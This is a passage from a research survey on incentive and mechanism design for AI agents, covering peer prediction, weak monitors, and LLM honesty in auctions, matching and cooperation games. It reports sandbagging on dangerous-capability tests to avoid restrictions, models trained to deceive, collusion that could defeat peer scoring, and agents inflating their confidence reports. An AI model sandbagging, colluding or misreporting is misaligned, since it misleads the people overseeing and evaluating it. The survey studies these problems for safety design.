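These results bear on current practice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published policies that attach stricter safeguards to higher scores on tests of dangerous abilities. If stricter safeguards mean less access for the model, such a policy rewards sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring low. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did this after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. However, the theoretical model assumes that the designer knows how bias relates to ability, and its advice reverses if that relation reverses. A developer that doesn't know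 whether its more capable models are more biased or less biased can't tell from the theory whether to rely on the test.

When all agents are equally able, a test of ability gives no information about bias. The best policy is then a single cap of 1 − √(m² + s²), where m is the average bias and s is its standard deviation. If the bias is certain to be 0.31, the cap is 0.69. If s is 0.22, the cap falls to 0.62. In an example where the bias takes one of two values, the human's loss grows with the uncertainty until s is about 0.22, then falls slightly. It falls because the cap already restrains the more biased agent, while the less biased agent's aims move closer to the human's.

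### Agents that score one another

With several agents, the designer can use each one's report to check the others. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, there are two agents, and the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the state is 1, both agents have the type "high". If it is 0, one is high and the other is low, and each agent is equally likely to be the high one. Each agent sees only its own type. The human wants both agents to take the action that matches the state, 0 or 1. The agents always prefer action 1, so without a mechanism they always take it and are right half the time.

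The designer can use what each type believes about the other agent. A high agent believes the other is high with probability 2/3, while a low agent is certain that the other is high. The designer pays each agent a quadratic score based on the beliefs of the type it reports. The score is twice the probability those beliefs assign to the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of both possible reports. The four possible pairs of reports give four possible scores.

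| | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports high | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports low | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, a high agent that tells the truth expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9. If it claims to be low, it expects 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. A low agent gets 1 by telling the truth and 7/9 by lying. Both types therefore do better by 2/9 when they tell the truth.

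The designer still has to make the agents obey. It requires action 1 if both agents report high and action 0 otherwise, and bans any other action. It also deducts 1 from the reward of an agent that takes action 1, which cancels the agent's preference for it. Only the score then influences what an agent reports, so honest reporting is an equilibrium and the human gets the right actions every time.

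A much stronger general theorem shows that a designer can implement any plan the agents can carry out, provided that there are at least two agents and a finite number of types, and that different types of an agent hold different beliefs about the other agents. Rewards must be free and have no upper limit, and the designer must know what each type believes.

In the example, a designer that misjudges the agents' beliefs can end up rewarding lies more than honesty. A high agent tells the truth only if it believes the probability that the other is high is at most 5/6. At a probability of 0.9, it gets 0.71 for telling the truth and 0.8 for lying.

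Beliefs also have to differ between types. If one version of a model shares its principal's aims and another does not, but both have the same training data and make the same predictions about other agents, they earn the same expected score whichever type they report. The score then gives the misaligned version no reason to reveal itself. When beliefs do differ, the score must be multiplied by the most an agent could gain by lying, divided by the squared distance between the two sets of beliefs, so slight differences require very large rewards. If two types put the chance that the other agent is a high type at 0.60 and 0.61, the squared distance is 0.0002, and the score must be multiplied by 5,000 times the possible gain. Rewards this large may be acceptable in training, where a reward is only a number, but not where rewards are money or computing time.

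Even unlimited rewards cannot guarantee honesty when agents' types vary continuously. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, shows that a lie of size h then lowers an agent's quadratic score by an amount proportional to h², while the agent's gain from lying can be proportional to h. If the gain is h and the loss is 100h², every lie smaller than 0.01 benefits the agent. Multiplying the score by ten lowers this limit to 0.001, but no multiplier lowers it to zero. Some designers may be able to tolerate the small lies that remain.

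The theorem also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium. In the two-agent example, another equilibrium is for one agent always to report high and the other always to report low. They score 1/9 and 1, and the human learns nothing. If the agents could make a binding agreement, both could always report high and earn 7/9 each, more than the average of 2/3 they earn by being honest. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out such outcomes to later work.

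### Peer prediction with language models

A designer that doesn't know the agents' beliefs can use a separate model to estimate the probabilities. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested this approach, called peer prediction, which doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. Several models answer the same question, and a small "expert" model estimates how likely each answer is before and after reading another model's answer. An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict the others. For example, if the expert's probability for a second model's answer rises from 0.2 to 0.4 after it reads the first model's answer, the first model scores log 2, or about 0.69.

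Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when all the models have the same prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. When priors differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the groups of participants and experts are large and drawn from the same population.

The main experiment first trained Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers, with a reward for whichever answer in each pair had the higher peer-prediction score. Although the expert model had only 135 million parameters, this second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly.

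Weak experts were often better than strong ones at exposing deception. A direct grader did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone learns little from a witness, so honest and dishonest witnesses score about the same, whereas a juror who depends on the witness does much better with an honest one.

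The results vary with the sizes of the expert and the participants. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model above its deceptive version on 80% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter expert did equally well with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44% of questions with 7-billion-parameter participants. Using a stronger expert can also make the score correlate negatively with correctness. The correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, whereas direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.24.

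How closely scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across topics within mathematics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The number of deceptive participants matters too. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher once at least two participants were deceptive. The 360-million-parameter expert was more resistant to deception, and its results became mixed only when three of the four were deceptive.

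These experiments support using peer prediction as a training signal and as a way to detect deception, though the models were small by current standards. They provide less evidence about incentives, because in most of the tests the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive, not trying to raise their scores. The results therefore do not show how an agent would behave if it knew the scoring rule and tried to exploit it.

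### Reading biases from disagreement

Peer scoring compares agents' reports, but Bergemann and colleagues also describe a mechanism that uses only agents' actions. Two agents each choose an action, and the human wants both actions to match the state. The agents have opposed biases of unknown size, but everyone knows how the two biases are related. Suppose agent 2's bias is always −0.5 times agent 1's, and the biases are 0.4 and −0.2. With no mechanism, agent 1 aims 0.4 above the state and agent 2 aims 0.2 below it.

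Let D be agent 2's action minus agent 1's. Under one version of the scheme, agent 1 pays a fine of 6.17D² and agent 2 pays 2.83D². Each agent balances its own aim against its fine. Agent 1 does best with an error of 0.4 + 6.17D, and agent 2 with an error of −0.2 − 2.83D. Subtracting the first error from the second gives D = −0.6 − 9D, so D = −0.06. The errors shrink to 0.03 and −0.03.

The gap between the actions is always one tenth of the difference between the biases, so a gap of −0.06 means a difference of −0.6. Since one bias is minus half the other, they must be 0.4 and −0.2. The fines are based on this information, so no separate round of reports is needed. By making the fines heavier in suitable proportions, the designer can bring both errors as close to zero as they like.

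Punishing disagreement would not be enough by itself. If both agents paid 4.5D², their actions would be just as close together but both about 0.1 too high. To set the right fines, the designer must know how the biases are related. The method also requires the biases to be opposed, which is a serious restriction for AI agents. Two copies of one model that both aim 0.4 too high never disagree, so they pay no fine and the error remains. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method no longer reaches the ideal outcome when the biases can vary independently.

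### A weaker agent as supervisor

A designer can also put one agent in charge of another. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak monitor that can detect a strong agent's bias but cannot do its work, and that may be biased itself. The human decides how much power to give the monitor. The human can let it choose between approving the strong agent and replacing it with a fixed action of 0.5, let it limit the agent's actions, or let it set the agent's rewards.

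Their formulas give the following average squared errors when the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the strong agent's is either 0 or 0.3.

| The monitor's power | Agent has no bias | Agent has a bias of 0.3 | Best if the chance of bias is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 | Below 9% |
| Set limits | 0.003 | 0.063 | 9% to 12% |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 | Above 12% |

A monitor that sets the rewards can remove the strong agent's bias, but only by replacing it with the monitor's own. Giving the monitor more power is therefore worthwhile only when the strong agent is likely enough to be biased.

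The human can do better by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules. Each schedule cancels one possible bias and rewards certain extreme actions. The strong agent is tempted to take an extreme action only if the monitor picks the schedule for the wrong bias, and the monitor dislikes those actions enough to choose correctly. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. But an honest mistake has the same effect as a lie. If the monitor's estimate is off by 0.05, the strong agent takes an extreme action in 5% of states, so the design would be reckless where such an action could do lasting damage.

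### Mechanisms that unfold over time

In the model so far, an agent makes one report and takes one action, but developers and marketplaces deal with the same agents repeatedly. Tian's October 2026 paper extends the framework to many periods. An agent's preferences, abilities and information can change, and its actions affect its future permissions. The revelation principle still holds, but the mechanism must deter plans that combine lies and disobedience across several periods.

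The extension shows how using a test score changes the score. Suppose an agent of ability 0.8 can score anything up to 0.8, and scoring x below its ability reduces its payoff by x²/2. A published score of s lowers its chance of later deployment by 0.5s, and it values deployment at 1, or 0.9 after discounting for the delay. If the developer always acts on the score, the agent does best to score 0.45 below its ability, so it scores 0.35. If the developer acts on the score only half the time, the shortfall is 0.225. The score matches the agent's ability only if the developer never uses it. More generally, the shortfall is proportional to the value of deployment, the sensitivity of deployment to the score and the probability that the developer uses the score.

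Tian also gives a reason for granting autonomy in stages. In one of his models, the designer at first gives most agents less control than it would if it knew their types, because otherwise other agents would gain by understating their own types. This shortfall shrinks as the agents' initial private information goes out of date. If 80% of an agent's type carries over from one period to the next, about a tenth of the shortfall is left after ten periods. But a separate shortfall can remain when the designer's rewards are too limited to secure obedience.

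Future work can serve as a reward. In another of Tian's examples, two agents compete for a single later deployment. Each agent's chance rises with its own performance and falls with the other's, so both have a reason to work harder even though nobody pays them for current performance. This reduces the need for free rewards, but only for agents that value being deployed.

### Do AI systems have preferences?

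All of these mechanisms assume that an agent has preferences that incentives can act on. One objection is that a language model has no preferences. Developers train it to predict text and then adjust it with complicated rewards, and nobody can identify a stable set of goals in the resulting model. The same model may also choose differently when its instructions change.

Bergemann and colleagues reply mainly with the idea of revealed preference. If an agent's choices are consistent, economists can describe them as if the agent were maximising some quantity, whatever happens inside it. An auctioneer, for example, can raise revenue without knowing how bidders' brains work. They cite a 2023 paper by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong, who found that GPT's choices in allocation problems often passed standard tests of consistency. They also cite Mazeika and colleagues, who found in 2025 that larger models'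 choices between pairs of options were more consistent with a single ranking. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to continue this trend, since agents with inconsistent preferences are easy to exploit in a market.

They accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt and treat their results as holding for a given prompt. This is reasonable when the prompt comes from the agent's principal, because the designer can treat the instructions as part of the unknown type. It is less convincing when the mechanism's own wording changes the agent's preferences, because then the agent has no fixed type to report.

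Some mechanisms also require more than consistent choices. A cap limits an agent whatever it wants, so the results on caps require only that the agent uses its remaining freedom predictably. For peer scoring and coupled rewards, the agent must also care about the designer's reward and weigh it against its other aims. A developer can instill this through training, which changes the agent until it does what earns the reward. A marketplace operator can't train the agents that visit, so it has to offer rewards that their principals value, such as money or access, which are limited and not free to provide.

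## Do AI agents report truthfully when the rules reward truth?

A strategy-proof mechanism makes honesty an agent's best choice, but the agent may not recognize or believe this, and people often don't. Deferred acceptance, which is used to assign places such as school seats, is strategy-proof for applicants, yet only 30% to 70% of people in laboratory experiments reported their true preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether language models report truthfully more often than people do.

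### How deferred acceptance works

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed deferred acceptance in 1962 for markets without prices. Suppose agents A, B and C each want a nursery place for a child, and nurseries X, Y and Z have one place each. Each agent submits a ranking of the nurseries, and each nursery has a priority order for the children.

| Agent | Ranking | Nursery | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
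| A | Y, X, Z | X | A, C, B |
| B | X, Y, Z | Y | B, A, C |
| C | X, Y, Z | Z | B, A, C |

A program then works through the applications:

1. A applies to Y, while B and C apply to X. C has higher priority than B at X, so X holds C's application and rejects B.
2. B applies to Y. B has higher priority there than A, so Y holds B and rejects A.
3. A applies to X, where it has the highest priority. X holds A and rejects C.
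4. C applies to Y, which keeps B. C then applies to Z, which has room.

A gets X, B gets Y and C gets Z. The outcome is stable, which means no agent and nursery would both prefer each other to what they have. The mechanism is strategy-proof for the agents because a rejection does not hurt their later applications, so B lost nothing at Y by trying X first. But the outcome is not efficient for the agents, since A and B would both gain by swapping places.

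Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) deletes applications that displaced another agent but later failed, such as C's application to X, which displaced B, and then runs the process again. It is efficient if agents are honest, but satisfies only weaker versions of stability and strategy-proofness. Top trading cycles lets agents trade their priorities, so A, which has top priority at X, trades with B, which has top priority at Y. It is efficient and strategy-proof but not stable. In this example, both mechanisms give Y to A and X to B, although C would rather have X and has higher priority there than B.

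### The matching experiment

Hoshino and colleagues tested these three mechanisms and two others. In random serial dictatorship, agents take turns in a random order, each picking their favourite remaining place. This mechanism is strategy-proof and efficient but not stable. The Boston mechanism, once used for the city's schools, works like deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final. It is neither stable nor strategy-proof. In the example, if B ranked the places honestly, it would fail to get X, find that A had already taken Y, and end up with Z. If B listed Y first, it would get Y.

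In two other market forms, agents negotiated by message for up to 30 rounds. In one, applicants met a randomly assigned partner each round, and in the other they chose whom to approach.

Each market had five applicants and five places. The cover story was about jobs, high schools or nurseries, and the experiment used five sets of preferences. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash each completed 100 trials per setting, for a total of 21,000 trials. All agents knew one another's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find.

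The mechanisms generally beat negotiation. Deferred acceptance produced a stable outcome in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while negotiation with random partners never exceeded 60%. Random serial dictatorship was efficient in at least 99% of trials, against at most 46% for negotiation with random partners. Letting applicants choose their partners helped, but most settings still fell below 70% on both measures. However, negotiation with chosen partners was stable in 99% or 100% of trials in three settings, and GPT-5.2 reached an efficient outcome in 84% to 93% of trials with one set of preferences.

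The agents were also more honest than people in most of the comparisons.

| Mechanism | Honest reports by agents | Honest reports by people |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison of agents with people, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and preferences of an earlier experiment with people. The human figures in the other rows come from studies with different instructions. People were more honest under EADA than under deferred acceptance, although only deferred acceptance is strategy-proof. The agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, as the theory predicts.

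Under the Boston mechanism, which has a simple loophole, many agents lied, and those that did often got a better place. Under EADA, where the loophole is more complicated, lying often backfired, even when the agents' preferences allowed a profitable lie.

Top trading cycles did not fit the pattern. It is strategy-proof and EADA is not, yet Gemini was generally more honest under EADA. GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under top trading cycles, as theory predicts. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that agents may have misunderstood the complicated rules of top trading cycles or reasoned too strategically. Complexity alone cannot explain the result, since EADA is at least as complicated. Another possible explanation is that EADA's description resembles that of deferred acceptance, for which published advice recommends honesty, while describing top trading cycles in terms of trading priorities suggests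 bargaining.

Because agents misreported their preferences, top trading cycles was efficient in fewer than half of the trials in some job-market settings. Agents, especially GPT-5.2, were also less honest when the story was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries, even though the rules and preferences were the same.

### Bidding in sealed auctions

Auctions measure honesty more finely, because a bid can differ from the bidder's value by a little or a lot. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran second-price auctions with three bidders whose values ranged from $0 to $49. Four older models bid too low on average, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too high. Newer models were almost perfectly honest under the standard wording.

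| Model | Average bid minus value |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 |

GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 bid their exact values, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by an average of $0.12.

The older models improved when the auction became easier to understand. In a version with a rising price, where an agent only decides whether to stay or leave, the average shortfall fell from $2.67 to about $0.50. Explaining that a bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays, cut the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95. Similarly, explaining that a rejection in deferred acceptance only sends an applicant to its next choice reduced the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order from 4.2% to 0.2%.

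An auction can give an item to the agent that values it most even when that agent bids dishonestly. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 sealed-bid auctions with each of two small models, using the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment. The agent that valued the item most won all 60. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equaled its value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B's matched its value only once and ranged from 75 to 100. A bid of 75 still wins when the next-highest value is 65, so an operator that checked only who won would not notice the difference. The experiment repeated nearly the same question 30 times, so it provides little evidence of how either model would bid at other values.

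### Why do the agents tell the truth?

An agent might report honestly because it understands the incentives, remembers a textbook case, or was trained to be honest. Any of these would produce a truthful bid in a second-price auction.

Agents' lies under the Boston mechanism are evidence that they respond to incentives, and so are the arguments newer models give for honesty. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, 55% of GPT-5's written plans relied mainly on a formal argument that honesty is the best strategy, compared with at most 1.2% for any of the older models. However, such explanations are an unreliable guide to what a model understands. When Zhu and colleagues told the older models why honesty was safe, the models' bids improved, but none of 600 plans repeated the reason.

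Other results suggest that models rely on memory. GPT-4o bid in much the same way whichever rule set the winner's payment, even though equilibrium bids differ greatly between those rules when three bidders have values spread evenly from zero.

| The winner pays | Equilibrium bid as a share of value | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|
| Its own bid | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| The second-highest bid | 1 | 0.88 |
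| The third-highest bid | 2 | 0.88 |

Bidding a little below value is sensible only under the first rule, and GPT-4o apparently carried the habit over to the others.

Claude Sonnet 5's errors are more revealing because it bid perfectly under the usual wording. Zhu and colleagues kept the second-price auction the same but replaced the phrase "second-highest bid" with a "price to win" set by the highest bid of any other player. Claude Sonnet 5 then often derived the equilibrium for an auction in which winners pay their own bids, and its average error rose from zero to $8.70. Bidding two-thirds of value, as in that equilibrium, would give an average error of about $8.20, so this mistake accounts for most of the change. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their exact values, which suggests that they worked from the rule itself or could recognise it in more forms.

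Hoshino and colleagues' agents also named matching mechanisms and dominant strategies that their prompts had not mentioned. This shows that they recognised the setting, though they may still have reasoned about it. Results from other games differ on how much recognition matters. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy was perfect on textbook games but dropped sharply on newly generated ones. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised familiar games without changing their structure. The models named the original game much less often under the heavier disguises but played about as well.

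The case that models are honest out of habit comes from a game in which theory predicts vague messages. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed a model a number between 0 and 1 and asked it to send a message to a receiver. The receiver wanted to match the number, while the model wanted the receiver to choose a number higher by a fixed bias. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium reveals only whether the number is above or below 0.26. Models instead tended to report the true number plus 0.12, which a receiver can easily decode. Telling them to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. When told how many intervals the equilibrium had, reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, so they could reason strategically but did not do so unprompted.

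However, this candour didn't leave the models worse off. If the receiver subtracts the 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.014, compared with about 0.050 in the vague equilibrium. The result is therefore weak evidence that models would stay honest when honesty would leave them worse off.

Agents became much less honest in an experiment that rewarded lying. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), six agents reported their confidence in their own contributions, and a coordinator selected the two with the highest reports. When agents were rewarded for being selected, their reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of those that could exaggerate past the cutoff did so. Adding a score for accuracy reduced the increase to 0.070 and the share exaggerating past the cutoff to 51.6%.

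The accuracy score failed because its penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit of selection is fixed. An agent just short of the cutoff might need to add only 0.05, for a penalty of 0.0025 times the weight of the score. Zhou and colleagues then designed payments that cancelled the benefit of selection, and gave the agents a tool that displayed the expected payoff of each possible report. The average gap between report and belief was 0.007 under one version and 0.014 under another that added a Clarke payment. When agents had the same tool but the payments did not cancel the benefit, the gap was 0.325. The agents therefore responded to the incentives they were shown, but the results do not establish that they could have worked out those incentives without the tool.

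A fixed habit is thus the least convincing general explanation. Understanding and memory are harder to separate, and the mix probably differs between models.

### A test that would separate the explanations

An auction with an unfamiliar payment rule could do this. Suppose the winner pays a weighted average of its own bid, with weight w, and the second-highest bid, with weight 1 − w. For three bidders with values drawn uniformly from a range starting at zero, the equilibrium bid is 2/(2 + w) times the bidder's value. An experimenter can vary w without changing the rest of the instructions.

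| Weight on own bid | Bid if the agent understands | Bid if it recalls a textbook case | Bid if it is always honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 or 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

If the rivals were programs that always bid 90% of their values, the best bids in the table would stay the same, and the agent would not have to guess how its rivals reason. The experimenter should also ask some agents for "a bid" and others to "state what the item is worth to you". If only the second group overbids when w is above zero, the request for a true statement has triggered a habit of honesty. Repeating the test with new cover stories would show whether a correct answer depends on familiar words.

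### Why the answer matters to a designer

If agents are honest by habit, a designer could use EADA and get its efficient outcomes despite its loopholes. But this would be risky in an open market, where principals can instruct or train their agents to look for profitable lies. If honesty comes from memory, designers should keep to well-known mechanisms and standard wording, and test each new description before using it. Hoshino and colleagues also recommend publishing explanations of a mechanism so that models can draw on them. If agents understand incentives, strategy-proofness matters more for them than for people, because agents will find loopholes that people miss.

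Differences in models' reasoning ability matter most in mechanisms that require strategic reasoning, such as peer scoring or an auction where winners pay their own bids. These differences are large. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), a benchmark in which profit depends on strategic pricing, total profit ranged from $266 to $2,976. GPT-5.4 earned $266 with no reasoning effort and $1,936 with high effort. Under such rules, a principal that pays for more computing can gain an advantage even if its product is no better. A strategy-proof mechanism removes most of that advantage.

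## Which rules make cooperation pay among AI agents?

Agents that report truthfully can still exhaust a common pool, because in a social dilemma an agent earns the most by acting selfishly. The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows what an agent earns.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
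| Defect | 3 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent one more point whatever the other agent does, so two self-interested agents get 1 point each when they could have had 2 by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on this game and three similar ones, with each model instructed to maximise its own points. In single games, the five recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step, while the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

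A model that defects under those instructions is following them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models no goal. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a project. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. If all seven agents belong to one group, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, but the group as a whole gains a net 0.6. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

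Four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode (gave five tokens or fewer). People in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and free-rode 69% of the time, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 and free-rode 51% of the time.

More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at low effort and 12.6 at high effort, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run. In that run the agents earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

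### Four ways to change the game

When the same agents play repeatedly, an agent that defects now can earn less in later rounds. Suppose two agents play again after each round with probability 0.8, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating earns 2 points per round for an expected five rounds, or 10 in total. Defecting in the first round earns 3, then 1 per round for an expected four more rounds, or 7 in total. If the probability of another round is δ, cooperation is an equilibrium when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

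For cooperation to pay, agents must not know which round is the last. If they do, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before it either, and so on back to the start. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) found that older models became more likely to defect near the end of ten-round games.

Reputation can sustain cooperation when agents change partners but can see a new partner's record. If future partners punish a defector, the incentive to cooperate is the same as with a fixed partner, but punishment can look like defection. Suppose A defects against B, and C later defects against A to punish it. D then meets C and sees only that C defected. If D punishes C, agents will learn not to punish anyone. D can avoid this mistake if C's record also shows that A had defected against B.

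A mediator is a program that chooses actions for agents that delegate to it, following a published plan. A good plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one delegates. When the other agent delegates, delegating earns 2, defecting independently earns 1 and cooperating independently earns 0. When the other agent does not delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting independently. If the mediator also cooperated on behalf of a lone delegator, the other agent could earn 3 by defecting.

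A contract changes the payoffs directly. If both agents sign an agreement that whoever defects pays the other 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each earns 1. Cooperating is then the best choice whatever the other agent does. In the pool game, agents could agree to pay 0.8625 for each token they take, split equally among the other three. This would have the same effect as the fee with refunds, without a designer to collect the money.

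Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support the same cooperative outcomes. If every player strictly prefers an outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this also requires a high enough chance of another round. The equilibria are subgame perfect, so threats are credible because agents would still want to follow their strategies after someone had defected. For reputation based only on a partner's own record, however, they prove only a Nash equilibrium.

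### The CoopEval results

The six models in CoopEval were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they played:

- a public goods game with three players;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

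Tewolde and colleagues tried every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions. Under repetition and reputation, agents saw the last three rounds and had an 80% chance of playing another round. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the agents then voted on which to use. The scores below run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates.

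| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
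| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Most of contracts' lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game but poorly in the public goods game. A contract can charge only the free-rider, but an agent relying on repetition cannot punish one free-rider without also hurting the third player.

The theorem does not predict these differences because it shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, so agents still have to settle on the cooperative one. Under reputation, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so their partners soon saw bad records. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

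Some models also failed to act on their own reasoning. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best choice, but then picked an action at random to stay unpredictable. Contracts were less vulnerable to weak models because one good proposal was often enough, and agents usually accepted the winning proposal.

A group of agents can earn a high average payoff and still divide it unequally. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned an average of 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 each player would have earned under full cooperation. Claude earned 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its result varied widely between repetitions.

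### What happens when successful agents spread?

Principals will tend to switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. All models start with equal shares of the population. Each step multiplies every model's share by a factor that grows with its payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

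Suppose half of a population always cooperates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and half always defects. Cooperators earn 1 point on average and defectors earn 2. If the factor is e raised to 0.1 times the payoff, the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 47.5% after one step and approaches zero over later steps. With the contract described above, cooperators earn 2 and defectors earn 1, so the cooperators' share rises to 52.5% after one step.

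The experiment followed the same pattern over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as GPT-4o disappeared. The score rose to 0.992 under repetition, 1.000 under mediation and 0.999 under contracts. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this test for reputation because partners change constantly under that mechanism, which did not fit the method.

Weak models caused much of the initial shortfall. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.243 while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86. Selection removed the models that handled the rules badly, but could only change the mix of six existing models. An open market would also attract agents trained to exploit the rules.

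### Do agents need rules that are easy to read?

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that CoopEval compared particular versions of each mechanism in stylised games. Another voting procedure could change the scores for contracts and mediation, and agents might use reputation better if they first agreed on how to judge a record. Tewolde suggests that agents may do better when they can easily see how a rule affects their choices, and that this "strategic legibility" could explain the ranking.

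The reputation results fit this explanation, since agents did worse when they saw more of the history, and 58% of their reasoning under reputation mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies. But contracts and mediators also bind the other agent, while repetition and reputation depend on what it will do later. An agent that understood reputation perfectly would still defect if it expected future partners to ignore its record. CoopEval's scores therefore cannot distinguish difficulty in reading the rules from distrust of the other players.

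Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, keeping the kind of agreement the same and changing how it was written. They used a board game in which two agents spend coloured chips to cross tiles. On some boards, each agent needed two chips from the other to reach its goal. The agents could negotiate a contract to supply chips for each other's tiles. In one version, software turned the deal into a structured list and carried it out. In the other, the deal stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model read the conversation to decide which moves the deal covered.

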